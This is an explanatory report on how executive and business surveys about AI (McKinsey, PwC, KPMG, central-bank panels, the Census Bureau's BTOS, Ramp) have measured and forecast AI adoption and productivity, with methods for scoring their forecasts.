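# How Well Executive Surveys About AI Have Predicted Adoption and Productivity

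## Who asks executives about AI, and what they ask

In executive surveys about AI, managers report whether their firms use it, what it has done for the business and what they expect from it. Consultancies, business media and the World Economic Forum have run these surveys since the mid-2010s, and central banks, universities and statistical offices now run them too. Company accounts have no line for AI, so researchers have tried substitutes such as job postings, online CVs and patents. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* that these measure AI use only indirectly. The usual way to find out whether an ordinary firm uses AI is therefore to ask someone who works there.

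Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) argue in *Firm Data on AI* for surveying senior executives. They say nobody, including technologists, AI companies and professional forecasters, knows enough to predict what AI will do in every part of the economy. Chief executives know their own part well, so they argue that researchers should ask thousands of them about their own firms and combine the answers. But a forecast about AI in a firm also depends on how the technology develops, and running an insurer or a chain of bakeries gives an executive no special knowledge of that.

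### Consultancies, business media and the World Economic Forum

McKinsey, the management consultancy, has published survey results on AI since 2017. The latest edition, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), uses online answers collected from 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. McKinsey surveys people at all levels of an organisation, so "executive survey" is a loose label. More than a quarter of the respondents who use AI in their own work were midlevel managers or staff with no managerial role. Thirty-six percent of all respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP, but this does not make the mix of large and small firms more representative. McKinsey also does not explain in its note on method how it found the respondents.

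KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, is stricter about rank. KPMG (2026) surveyed 2,110 senior executives in 20 countries and territories for the first edition of its Global AI Pulse. According to KPMG's *Growing adoption signals progress as cost visibility and accountability drive AI value* (2026), respondents had to be managing directors or above at companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million, or $50 million in smaller countries, which excludes small businesses.

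Two other survey series get a lot of attention. PwC, a competitor of KPMG, surveys chief executives every year and publishes the answers in January, around the time of the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. For its *Future of Jobs* reports, the Forum, a Swiss foundation with large companies as members, asks big employers how they expect technology and other forces to change their workforces over roughly the next five years.

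Consultancies give these reports away and earn their money from clients. Tinkoff and Van der Veken both lead QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, and KPMG offers to help clients scale AI "with confidence" on the same web page as its survey. The commercial interest is clearest where the reports single out a top group of respondents and describe what sets it apart, because consultants can sell the practices they describe. McKinsey picks out the 6% who credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and call its value significant, then lists the management practices that distinguish them. KPMG similarly distinguishes a leading 11% by how they build AI into the running of the company.

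None of this makes the percentages false. McKinsey also published the awkward findings that far fewer respondents reported AI-related job cuts in 2026 than had expected them a year earlier, and that the share crediting AI with any operating profit had not changed. The choice of questions and respondents gives more reason for caution than the arithmetic does.

### Central banks, universities and statistical offices

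Most surveys in the second family began as ways to track the economy, and their owners added questions about AI later. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta has run the Survey of Business Uncertainty since 2014 and now gets about 1,000 responses a month. The Bank of England launched its Decision Maker Panel in 2016 and gets about 2,500. Both banks want early readings on sales, employment and other business conditions, so their respondents are used to making forecasts. The Atlanta Fed also asks its respondents to assign probabilities to different outcomes for next year's sales and staffing.

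According to Yotzov and colleagues, recruiters identify a likely executive and telephone to confirm the person's position and company before enrolling them in the online panel. A team at the University of Nottingham makes the calls for the British panel. More than 90% of the British respondents are chief executives, finance directors or other senior managers, compared with 70% of the American ones. Neither bank pays respondents, which the researchers consider a strength because paid online surveys attract impostors. They think executives take part to share their opinions, see the results and stay on good terms with the central bank.

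Between November 2025 and January 2026, the same researchers put matching questions about AI to these two panels, a Bundesbank panel of German firms and an Australian panel at Macquarie University. Nearly 6,000 executives answered. A British research council, an American foundation and a Stanford University programme funded the study.

Duke University started the CFO Survey in 1996, and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta became partners in 2020, according to the CFO Survey's *About the Survey*. A network of finance executives helps to find participants. They range from owner-operators and controllers of small firms to finance chiefs of Fortune 500 companies, according to *Dialogue Review*'s *The trouble with tariffs*. The sample in a normal quarter is fairly small. *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff Concerns, Uncertainty*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of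 Business (2026), reported 473 respondents. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, a special study of AI by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), reached 734. About 600 of those responses came through the regular survey, and the rest came from members of a finance executives' association, Nasdaq contacts and Duke alumni, according to the CFO Survey's *CFO Survey AI Dashboard*.

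The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) is by far the largest of these surveys. The Bureau draws about 1.2 million businesses from its register and splits them into six panels. Each panel reports once every 12 weeks, so new results come out every two weeks. The Bureau contacts businesses by email or letter, and answering is voluntary. Bonney and colleagues put the response rate at about 16% in the first months of the AI questions. The Bureau weights the answers to represent all private employers outside farming.

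The Bureau does not screen BTOS respondents for seniority. When it tested the AI questions, some respondents worked in finance or accounting and did not know their company's technical plans. The tests suggested that such people would correctly tick "do not know". BTOS is therefore a survey of firms more than of executives, but it is included here because the Bureau repeatedly asks the same firms what they do now and what they expect to do in six months.

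Taxpayers fund BTOS, and the Bureau's stated purpose is to inform policymakers and businesses. The Bureau has no AI services to sell. It must keep the burden on respondents low, so the regular questionnaire has only two questions about AI, and more detailed questions come in occasional supplements.

### Use, effect and expectation

The questionnaire for the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), which includes an AI supplement, contains a clear example of each kind of answer executives give about AI.

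- **Present use.** For a stated two-week period, "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in any of its business functions?" The options are yes, no and do not know.
- **Attributed effect.** Looking back over half a year, "how did the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) affect" the number of people the firm employs? The respondent picks increased, decreased or did not change.
- **Expectation.** Looking half a year ahead, "do you think this business will be using Artificial Intelligence" for at least one function? The options are again yes, no and do not know.

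A well-informed manager can answer the question about AI use from what they know. The question about its effect is much harder, because it requires comparing the firm with how it would have performed without AI, which nobody can observe. Baslandze and colleagues defend asking it because ordinary company results mix AI's effect with everything else that happened that year, and they would rather have the executive separate the two. This replaces a statistical problem with a personal judgement, which may or may not be an improvement.

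Only expectations are forecasts, and some are easier to check than others. If a firm expects to use AI by next spring, researchers can ask it then whether it does. An expectation that AI will raise productivity by 2% is harder to check, because the later figure will be either an executive's estimate of AI's effect or a measure of total productivity, which many other things also influence.

Executives can give different answers about the effects AI has had and the effects they expect. In the four panels that Yotzov and colleagues combined, 89% of firms reported that AI had no effect on productivity over the past three years, but executives in the same panels expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three. The headline "Executives see productivity gains from AI" would be misleading unless it was clear that the gains were expected.

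Such blurring is common. Within a few lines, KPMG says that 64% of respondents report meaningful business value, that 39% are scaling AI or driving its use across the organisation, and that organisations plan to spend an average of $186 million over the next 12 months. JD Supra's *The State of AI*, an article about a survey of nearly 110 large companies, presents leaders' answers as what the companies are "actually doing" with AI. BABL AI's *New International Survey Finds 70% of Firms Using AI* (2026) describes the executives' own judgements in *Firm Data on AI* as AI's "measurable impact". Public institutions do this too. In a press release on the CFO Survey, Richmond Fed (2025) stated that the proportion of small firms investing in AI "will greatly increase in 2026", although the finance chiefs had said only that they expected to invest.

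### Adoption, intensity and productivity

*Adoption* is a yes-or-no measure of whether a firm uses AI. The share of firms that say yes depends heavily on the question, the period and the population. For American firms in late 2025, it ranged from about 18% in BTOS (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*) to 78% in the Survey of Business Uncertainty. Some published figures are also *employment-weighted*, meaning they count each firm in proportion to its staff. This raises the result because large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports an adoption rate of 18% of firms, or 32% when the same BTOS answers are employment-weighted.

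*Intensity of use* is how much AI a firm uses once it uses any. It has no standard unit. McKinsey asks whether an organisation is experimenting, piloting or scaling, and 44% of the AI-using organisations in its 2026 survey had reached the scaling stage. Yotzov and colleagues ask executives how much they use AI in their own working week, and the average is 1.5 hours. Baslandze and colleagues measure spending. The median firm with fewer than 500 workers expected to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median larger firm expected to spend $258. They call adoption "widespread but shallow", a pattern that an adoption rate alone would not show.

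*Labour productivity* is output per worker or per hour worked. Executives rarely have a figure for output as economists define it, so the surveys use sales or revenue per employee. This substitute is imperfect because a firm that raises its prices by 5% and loses no customers has 5% more revenue per employee without producing anything extra. Yotzov and colleagues ask about the *volume* of sales per employee, which should exclude price rises if respondents read the question carefully.

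Workers can also produce more simply because they have more equipment, which economists call capital deepening. *Total factor productivity* is the growth in output that remains after subtracting the contributions of labour, capital and other inputs. With only labour and capital in the picture, the standard sum is:

growth in labour productivity = (capital's share of income × growth in capital per worker) + growth in total factor productivity

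Suppose labour productivity grows by 2%, capital per worker grows by 3% and capital earns a third of income. Capital deepening accounts for one percentage point of the productivity growth, and total factor productivity accounts for the other. AI complicates this split because most firms rent it. Baslandze and colleagues find that subscriptions, services and training, which count as running costs, make up 65% of AI spending at small firms and 54% at large ones. Because their estimate of total factor productivity starts from revenue, it reflects changes in bought-in services and profit margins as well as real efficiency gains.

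BTOS, the CFO Survey and the central-bank panels ask about individual firms, over horizons of six months to three years. They do not ask about *transformative AI*, which is AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

### What "AI" has meant in the questions

The Census Bureau's 2018 Annual Business Survey measured AI use by asking about five technologies: automated guided vehicles, machine learning (software that learns patterns from data), machine vision, natural language processing and voice recognition. It did not mention AI itself, and Bonney and colleagues note that some firms may have ticked a box for equipment with no AI in it. The 2019 edition named and defined AI, alongside robotics, specialised software and cloud computing.

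When the Census Bureau began asking about AI in BTOS in September 2023, it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". The question was meant to cover more than simple tasks like drafting emails, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A firm whose staff used a chatbot only for correspondence could truthfully answer no. In November 2025 the Bureau widened the wording to any business function. It kept the 2023 examples beside the main question, which list machine learning first and do not mention generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot appear only in a separate question in the supplement.

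The central-bank researchers instead give executives a list of technologies covering both periods, from robotics and autonomous vehicles to text generation with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A firm therefore counts as an AI user whether it has a welding robot or a chatbot subscription. Text generation was the most common choice, at 41% of firms.

McKinsey has changed the amount of use that qualifies as well as the technology. In 2017 an organisation had to use AI in a core part of its business or at scale. In 2018 and 2019 it needed at least one AI capability embedded in its processes or products, from 2020 it had to have adopted AI in at least one function, and since 2025 the test has been regular use in at least one function. The 2026 survey also has separate questions on agents, which McKinsey defines as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry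 out several steps of a workflow on their own. (The "virtual agents" among the Census Bureau's examples are closer to customer-service chatbots.)

Executives who predicted in 2018 that their firms would be using AI within five years were probably thinking of machine learning or robots. Many of those firms have since started paying for a chatbot, so whether the predictions came true depends on whether that counts as using AI.

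## How to turn a survey answer into a forecast that can be scored

Anyone who scores a forecast should decide what would make it right before looking up what happened, to avoid arguing afterwards over questions such as whether a chatbot counts. Most of the work is careful copying, and the arithmetic is short.

### The procedure

1. Copy the exact question and its answer options, because headlines often drop words that matter.
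2. Write down the population, the threshold and the date. The population is who answered and how the surveyor weighted them. The threshold is the smallest change that counts. The clock starts when people answer, which may be months before the results come out.
3. Find a later measure of the same thing. Ideally this is the same question in the past tense, put to the same people. Note whether the outcome is something executives reported or something measured without asking them.
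4. Compute the signed error and the realisation ratio.
5. Compare the result with a no-change forecast.

Call the value at the time of the survey B, the forecast F and the realised outcome R. Then:

signed error = F − R

realisation ratio = (R − B) ÷ (F − B)

error of the no-change forecast = B − R

Suppose 10% of firms use AI today, 16% expect to be using it in a year, and 14% are using it a year later. The signed error is +2 percentage points and the realisation ratio is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. A no-change forecast would have been 4 points too low, so the survey was more accurate. A survey that forecasts any change beats the no-change forecast only if its ratio is above 0.5, because at 0.5 the outcome is halfway between today's value and the survey's forecast.

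With several forecasts, it helps to average the errors both with and without their signs. Errors of +10 and −10 points average to zero with their signs, which correctly shows no lean towards optimism, but to 10 without them, because both forecasts were 10 points out.

### A share of respondents is not a probability

"60% of executives expect X" measures how many executives expect X, not how sure any of them are. Suppose the 60% who say yes each put the chance of X at 55%, and the 40% who say no each put it at 45%. Their average estimate is then 51%, so reading the survey result as a 60% probability would overstate their confidence.

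The same problem arises when executives predict what their own firms will do. Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, worked out how much yes-or-no answers can reveal in the best case, where people know the true odds and say yes whenever the chance is above one half. At least half of those who say yes will then go on to do the thing, and at most half of those who say no. If s is the share who say yes, this gives:

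s ÷ 2 ≤ share who later do it ≤ (1 + s) ÷ 2

If 60% of respondents say yes to a survey question about whether they will do something, the share who actually do it could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, even if everyone answers rationally. In an extreme example from Manski, everyone has a 51% chance of doing something, so everyone says yes and about half do it.

Manski tried the formula on a survey that asked young Americans in autumn 1973 what they would be doing in October 1974. Forty-three percent of the men expected to be taking academic courses, and 33% were. That is well inside the permitted range of 22% to 72%, so the gap does not show that the men were over-optimistic. Other answers failed the test. Of the men who expected to be taking vocational courses, only 16% were, but at least half would have been if their answers had been rational. In *Predicting Behavior from Intention-to-buy Measures*,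 Bemmaor (1995) derived bounds for shoppers' buying plans and found that several data sets were consistent with them.

The formula works only if luck differs from one respondent to the next, so that good and bad surprises roughly cancel out. That is doubtful for AI, because a much better AI model, or a disappointing one, changes the odds for thousands of firms at once. The outcome can then fall outside the range even if every executive judged the odds sensibly.

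Questions with more than two options are even harder to score. Das, Dominitz and van Soest (1998), in *Comparing Predictions and Outcomes*, extended Manski's method to questions with answers such as "decrease", "no change" and "increase". Take a chief executive who sees a 40% chance that profits will rise, a 35% chance of no change and a 25% chance of a fall. She answers "increase" if she picks the most likely outcome, but "no change" if she picks the median outcome. The surveyor does not know which rule she used.

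It is still worth scoring the share, because journalists and investors use it as a forecast. The score shows how far wrong they would have gone by doing so. It is a weaker test of the executives' own judgement. The method also has to fit the type of statement:

- If executives say what they expect of their own firms, compare the share who expected it with the share of firms where it happened, using the formulas above.
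- If they give an amount, the same formulas work on the average. The 1.4% productivity gain that executives in the four central-bank and university panels expected over three years falls due around the start of 2029.
- If they give a probability for their own firm, square the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.
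- If they all predict one event in the wider world, such as AI transforming their industry, the outcome is simply yes or no. Report what percentage were right. If the question never defined "transforming", leave it unscored.

Manski prefers asking for probabilities, because the average of rational respondents' probabilities is a forecast of the share who will act. But this method requires respondents to have a definite probability in mind, and Manski has since discussed research that gives reasons to doubt that they do, or that they report it accurately.

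### A full example: PwC's forecast for 2024

On 15 January 2024 PwC (2024) published its 27th annual survey of chief executives. PwC asked them "To what extent will generative AI increase or decrease" profitability, among other things, at their company in the next 12 months. Forty-six percent expected it to increase profitability.

The population was 4,702 CEOs in 105 countries and territories, weighted by each country's GDP. They answered between 2 October and 10 November 2023, so the forecast was due in autumn 2024. The threshold was an increase of 5% or more, which is what PwC's chart labelled the 46% as expecting.

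PwC then ran the follow-up survey itself. Between 1 October and 8 November 2024, it asked 4,701 CEOs how generative AI had affected the same outcomes over the previous 12 months, and 34% reported higher profitability.

signed error = 46 − 34 = +12 points

later share ÷ earlier share = 34 ÷ 46 = 0.74

The 0.74 would equal the realisation ratio only if no CEOs had already credited generative AI with higher profits in autumn 2023. PwC's report doesn't give that starting share, but it was probably above zero, since about a third of the CEOs said their companies had already adopted generative AI throughout. If the share was 22%, a no-change forecast would have been as accurate as the survey, because 22% and 46% are both 12 points from the 34% outcome. The survey did better if the share was below 22%. That seems likely, as ChatGPT was less than a year old, but it is a guess.

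PwC's two reports allow the same comparison for three other effects.

| Effect of generative AI | Expected, autumn 2023 | Reported, autumn 2024 | Signed error (points) | Later share ÷ earlier share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees use their time more efficiently | 64% | 56% | +8 | 0.88 |
| Higher revenue | 41% | 32% | +9 | 0.78 |
| Higher profitability | 46% | 34% | +12 | 0.74 |
| Lower headcount | 25% | 13% | +12 | 0.52 |

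All four forecasts were too high. PwC (2025) described the results as "slightly below the heady expectations" of the year before, which is fair for employees' time but somewhat understates the shortfall in profitability. Its chart of predictions and outcomes left out headcount, where the share reporting the outcome was about half the share that had predicted it.

Sampling error does not explain the 12-point gap in profitability. With two random samples of this size, chance would move the gap by only about 2 points either way. PwC's samples are not random and the GDP weighting adds noise, but these probably don't account for 12 points. The score has more serious weaknesses than sampling error.

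PwC compared two groups of CEOs rather than tracking individuals. AB magazine, an accountancy publication, wrote that only 34% "reported seeing those gains" a year later, which sounds as if the same people had answered twice. Companies with revenue of up to $100 million made up 31% of the first group and 36% of the second. The mix of CEOs can also affect the results. After adjusting for industry, company size and other factors, PwC estimated that a CEO who expected to leave within a year had a 26% chance of reporting higher profits from generative AI, compared with 40% for one who expected to stay more than ten years.

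PwC's totals cannot show whether the optimists were the ones who gained, because they don't track individual companies. The 34% could all have come from companies that expected higher profits, or all from companies that did not. Das and colleagues could make this comparison because they used a Dutch panel that asked the same households every year, in matching words, what would happen to their income in the next 12 months and what had happened in the last 12. Of the households that expected a moderate fall between 1984 and 1989, 35% later reported a fall of any size and 53% reported no change.

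The outcomes are also the CEOs' own judgements, and it is hard to work out how much profit came from generative AI. Household income is easier to work out, but people still have trouble reporting it accurately. Das and colleagues found that people who reported no change in income had typically gained about 1% after inflation.

The percentages also don't measure the size of the gains. If 46% of companies had expected profits to rise by 5% and the rest had expected no change, the average expected gain would have been 2.3%. If 34% then gained 10% and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would have been 3.4%, higher than expected even though fewer companies gained.

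The threshold may also have changed. In its 2025 chart, PwC counted everyone who reported a slight, moderate or significant increase in profitability, and did not mention 5%. If some of the "slight" increases were below 5%, fewer than 34% met the original threshold and the true error was more than 12 points.

Anyone who read the 46% as a forecast of next year's answer would have been too optimistic. But even taken at face value, the 12-point error does not prove that the CEOs were irrational, because under Manski's formula, 46% saying yes is consistent with any outcome from 23% to 73%.

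### Why the next round has no clean score

In the survey published in January 2025, 49% of CEOs expected generative AI to increase profitability over the next 12 months. This time there was a proper no-change forecast of 34%, the share who had just reported an increase. The 49% forecast would be more accurate than the no-change forecast if at least 42% of CEOs reported higher profits by autumn 2025, because the halfway point between the two forecasts is 41.5%.

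PwC surveyed CEOs again that autumn, but asked about revenue and costs instead of profitability, and about AI in general instead of generative AI. According to Tech.co's *Study*, an article on the results, 30% reported higher revenue from AI and 26% reported lower costs. PwC's *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low* (2026) adds that 12% reported both and 56% reported neither.

A company can earn more revenue and still make less profit, so the 19-point difference between 49% and 30% is not the forecast's error. NTD's *Majority of CEOs Not Seeing Financial Benefit From AI Deployment* (2026) reports that almost a quarter of the CEOs said their costs had gone up after they adopted AI. The answers only show that the share with higher profits is between 12% and 44%, because the 12% with higher revenue and lower costs must have gained and the 56% with neither cannot have. The signed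 error is therefore between +5 and +37 points, too wide a range to use as a score.

The no-change forecast was still probably more accurate. The survey-based forecast would have been closer only if nearly every CEO who reported higher revenue or lower costs had also seen higher profits. The share reporting higher revenue also barely changed, from 32% in the 2025 report to 30% in the 2026 report, even though the question now covered all kinds of AI. This is weak evidence at best, because the new wording may have changed what CEOs counted as a gain. PwC's press release describes the 56% as having seen "no *significant* financial benefit" (emphasis added), whereas the year before PwC had counted slight increases.

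### Common scoring mistakes

News reports are a risky source of outcomes. Fortune (2026) wrote that only 10% to 12% of companies in PwC's 2026 survey saw benefits "on the revenue or cost side", but 12% was the share that saw both. Using Fortune's figure as the outcome for the 49% forecast would give an error of at least 37 points, the top of the possible range.

Taking the outcome from a different survey can be just as misleading. BCG's press release *Nearly Nine in Ten CEOs See Some Cost or Revenue Benefits* (2026) reported that nearly 90% of CEOs were seeing cost or revenue benefits from AI "in targeted areas". In PwC's survey, published six months earlier, the share seeing benefits was 44%. AI may have improved in between, but a benefit in one targeted area is also much easier to claim than a company-wide benefit. Scored against BCG's figure, the forecast from PwC's CEOs would look about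 40 points too pessimistic.

A smaller but common mistake is to confuse percentage points with percent. A fall from 46% to 34% is a drop of 12 percentage points, or 26%. Another is to score a forecast before it falls due, which is especially tempting with the World Economic Forum's five-year forecasts.

The worst mistake is to score only the forecasts that people remember. A failed prediction that AI would wipe out a quarter of jobs gets quoted for years, while a forecast of 14% that came in at 13% gets little attention. Even within PwC's 2024 survey, a critic could pick headcount and conclude that CEOs were wrong by half, while a defender could pick employees' time and conclude that they were nearly right. The remedy is to list every forecast in a survey series before looking up any outcomes, score all those that can be scored, and keep the rest on the list. If surveyors tended to drop questions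 because the answers were disappointing, the forecasts left to score would make executives look like better forecasters than they are. There is no sign that PwC dropped its profitability question for that reason.

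## How to choose the adoption figure to score against

Suppose someone predicted in 2020 that half of all companies would be using AI by the end of 2025. The prediction was far too low by McKinsey's figure, far too high by the Census Bureau's, and nearly right by the figure in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, counts how many of its customers pay for AI.

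| Source and date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, June–July 2025 | 88% | Respondents worldwide whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | 78% | US firms that use any of seven categories of AI technology, employment-weighted |
| Ramp, December 2025 | 46.6% | Ramp's business customers that pay for AI |
| BTOS, December 2025 | about 18% | US employers that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks |

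### Counting firms or counting jobs

The 78% is employment-weighted, so it measures the share of American jobs at firms that use AI. The 18% measures the share of firms that use AI, though people often quote both figures as estimates of that share. If an economy had nine shops with 10 employees each and a manufacturer with 910, and only the manufacturer used AI, the firm-weighted rate would be 10% and the employment-weighted rate would be 91%. Neither rate shows how many of the manufacturer's employees have ever used AI.

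The American economy is lopsided in the same way. According to Allen, 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees and provide about 27% of jobs, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employees provide 56%. The mix of firm sizes in the BTOS sample roughly matches these shares of firms. In the Survey of Business Uncertainty, however, firms with at least 250 employees supplied 27% of the answers about AI. Because that sample has far too many large firms, its unweighted result of 69% is not the share of American firms that use AI either.

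The 69% that Yotzov and colleagues report for four countries, which matches the earlier figure only by coincidence, needs similar care. They weighted the American, British and German answers by employment but not the Australian ones, then averaged the four results, weighting each country by its number of responses. They describe the result as the share of firms that use AI, but it does not measure that share in any of the four countries.

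Allen thinks the two American surveys differ mainly because they sample and count different things. The employment-weighted BTOS figures in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* suggest that weighting explains only a modest part of the gap.

| Comparison | Survey of Business Uncertainty | BTOS | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As usually quoted | 78% | 18% | 60 points |
| Both employment-weighted | 78% | 32% | 46 points |
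| Both employment-weighted, with more similar questions | 54% | 41% | 13 points |

Using the same weights narrows the 60-point gap by 14 points. The last row compares firms that use large language models with firms whose workers use AI in their tasks, which the Census Bureau asked about in its supplement. The two measures differ slightly, but the gap shrinks by another 33 points, so the question asked seems to matter more than the weighting.

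That makes sense because the two surveys ask different questions. Executives in the Survey of Business Uncertainty pick from a list of technologies, with no time limit beyond "currently", while BTOS respondents answer one general question about the past two weeks. An executive who doesn't consider a warehouse robot AI may still tick "robotics".

The surveys also differ in who answers them. About 10% to 11% of BTOS respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI, but even if all of those businesses did, the BTOS rate would only reach about 29%. Allen also suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Only about 10% of businesses answered BTOS while the AI supplement was running. That still came to roughly 117,000 businesses, but the Bureau's weights cannot correct for any difference in interest in AI between the businesses that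 answered and those that did not.

### Why McKinsey's figure is higher still

McKinsey's worldwide sample probably does not explain its 88% figure. In the four panels, the American rate was above the four-country average, so if those countries are representative, including foreign companies should lower the figure.

Company size explains more of the gap, because many of McKinsey's respondents work for very large companies. But in BTOS, even very large firms in information, professional services and finance reported adoption rates of only 50% to 60%. If all of McKinsey's respondents came from firms like these, its figure would still be about 30 points higher than theirs.

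The rest must come from how the question is worded and who chooses to answer it. A company counts as having "regular use in at least one function" even if only its marketing team uses AI regularly. People whose employers ignore AI also have less reason to fill in a questionnaire about it, which would push the figure up, though any estimate of how much would be a guess.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also puts adoption at 88% of surveyed organisations. This looks like McKinsey's number quoted again, so it should not count as separate evidence. The same report puts the use of generative AI at 70%, which is the better figure for a forecast about generative AI.

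### What happened when the Census Bureau changed its question

Reported AI use jumped when the Census Bureau widened its question from use in "producing goods or services" to use in any business function. The share answering yes rose from 10% in September 2025 to 17.3% in November, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group.

This is close to a natural experiment. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, the Bureau had drawn its sample in July and kept it until the following July, so a new sample cannot explain the jump. Because of a government shutdown, the Bureau collected no data from 1 October to 13 November, so about two months of real growth could have contributed to the jump. But under the old wording, AI use had risen by only 3.9 points in the year to September, or about a third of a point per month. At that pace,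 real growth would account for less than one point of the 7.3-point jump.

The Bureau launched its AI supplement on the same day as the new wording, and the extra questions could have helped people remember using AI. It dropped the supplement in February. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's compilation of the Bureau's results, gives 18.9% for late January, 17.5% for early February and 18.9% for early March. So the supplement may have added about one percentage point, but not seven.

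The effect of the new wording varied widely by industry. Allen found that reported use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. This may be because professional firms sell documents and analysis, so using AI to help write them already counted as production under the old question, whereas a factory that used AI only for marketing and accounts had to answer no. Firm size also mattered. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, plotted the Bureau's data and found that reported use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by February 2026.

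Multiplying old BTOS figures by 1.7 and treating them as new ones is therefore a mistake. The results would be roughly right for the whole country, but too high for professional services and much too low for manufacturing. The change in the question also means that some forecasts can't be checked against the survey. In August 2025, firms said whether they would be using AI to produce goods or services within six months, but by February 2026 the Bureau was no longer asking about that use.

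The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) estimates what the old question missed in another way. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, gives firms a list of eight AI technologies and also asks what they use them for. Only about 21% of the EU firms that use AI use it in production, compared with 35% for marketing and sales. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. Applied to the American rate of about 7% in early 2025, this relationship predicts that 34% of American firms used AI for some purpose, or 45% if applied to the 10% rate from just before the question changed.

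The new BTOS question produced an adoption figure of 17%. The economists suspect that much of the remaining difference comes from Eurostat's list of technologies, since a firm is more likely to recognise a named technology than to remember it unprompted. Eurostat also excludes firms with fewer than 10 employees, but the economists found that applying the same exclusion to BTOS made little difference.

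The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order renamed AI. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI, and gives new examples that include generative tools for marketing and coding. Reported use was 24.6% in the last survey with the old name and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. The new name has had no visible effect on these figures, but the new examples could have offset a drop it caused. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that more businesses now answer "do not know".

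### Was Ramp right about the official figures?

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, had argued for nearly a year before the November change that the Census Bureau was missing most business use of AI. He thought the question's phrase "goods and services" confused people, especially at software companies, and that the question left out finance, sales and customer service, where firms use AI heavily.

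The Bureau's own interviews support Kharazian. Some respondents said they did not see their business as producing goods or services, so the question did not seem to apply. Others answered no but later described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. Kharazian was less fair when he wrote that the official rate had "refused to budge", because the rate rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% two years later.

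The official figure may well also be too low as a measure of any AI use. Allen cites the Real-Time Population Survey, in which about 41% of American workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for their job. But according to BTOS, only 32% of employees worked at firms that used AI. The first share should not be larger than the second, because anyone who uses AI for their job works somewhere that AI is used. BTOS leaves out government and farms, and workers may exaggerate, but the most likely explanation is that many businesses do not count their staff's use of chatbots as the business using AI. The Bureau's supplement supports this explanation, because it found some firms that did not report using AI even though their workers used it in their tasks.

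Ramp's 46.6% can't be taken as the figure for American business, because its customers are companies that chose its cards and software, not a random sample. JPMorganChase's measure, based on small businesses' payments for AI services, is far lower. Firms in its 2025 cohort, which took up AI much faster than older ones, reached 10% after six months. Even that measure is generous, because it still counts businesses as adopters after they stop paying for AI. JPMorganChase's figures for current users are therefore the ones to compare with Ramp's or with BTOS.

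Payment records also miss free tools and AI built into other software. Kharazian acknowledges that Ramp probably undercounts businesses that get Gemini, Google's AI model, at no extra cost with their Google Workspace plans. Ramp's customer mix probably raises its adoption figure, while missing free and built-in AI lowers it, and the two errors may not cancel out.

Ramp's data are more useful for tracking growth than for measuring the level of adoption. TechInformed reports that Ramp's rate rose from 46.6% in December 2025 to 56% in July 2026, a relative increase of about 20%. The BTOS rate rose from 17.7% to 21.8% over the same months, a relative increase of about 23%. The growth is similar even though Ramp's rate is more than twice the BTOS rate.

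Monthly movements can mislead. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported no growth in November 2025, and a month later the company reported the largest rise since April. BTOS has had similar false alarms. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies", based on a dip of about two points. Willison's update shows large firms averaging 40.7% a year later. The new survey wording accounts for much of that increase, but their rate also rose steadily after the wording changed.

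### The longer record

McKinsey's 2017 survey set a much higher bar for AI use than the later ones, so this comparison starts in 2018.

| Year | McKinsey | US official surveys | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 47% | under 6% | | |
| 2019 | 58% | about 3% | | |
| 2020 | 50% | | | |
| 2021 | 56% | | 7.7% | |
| 2022 | 50% | | | |
| 2023 | 55% | 3.7% (September) | 8.1% | about 12% (September) |
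| 2024 | 72%, then 78% | 5.4% (February) | 13.5% | |
| 2025 | 88% | 10% (September), 17.3% (November, new wording) | 20% | |
| 2026 | 89% | 24.6% (early October) | | 35% (June) |

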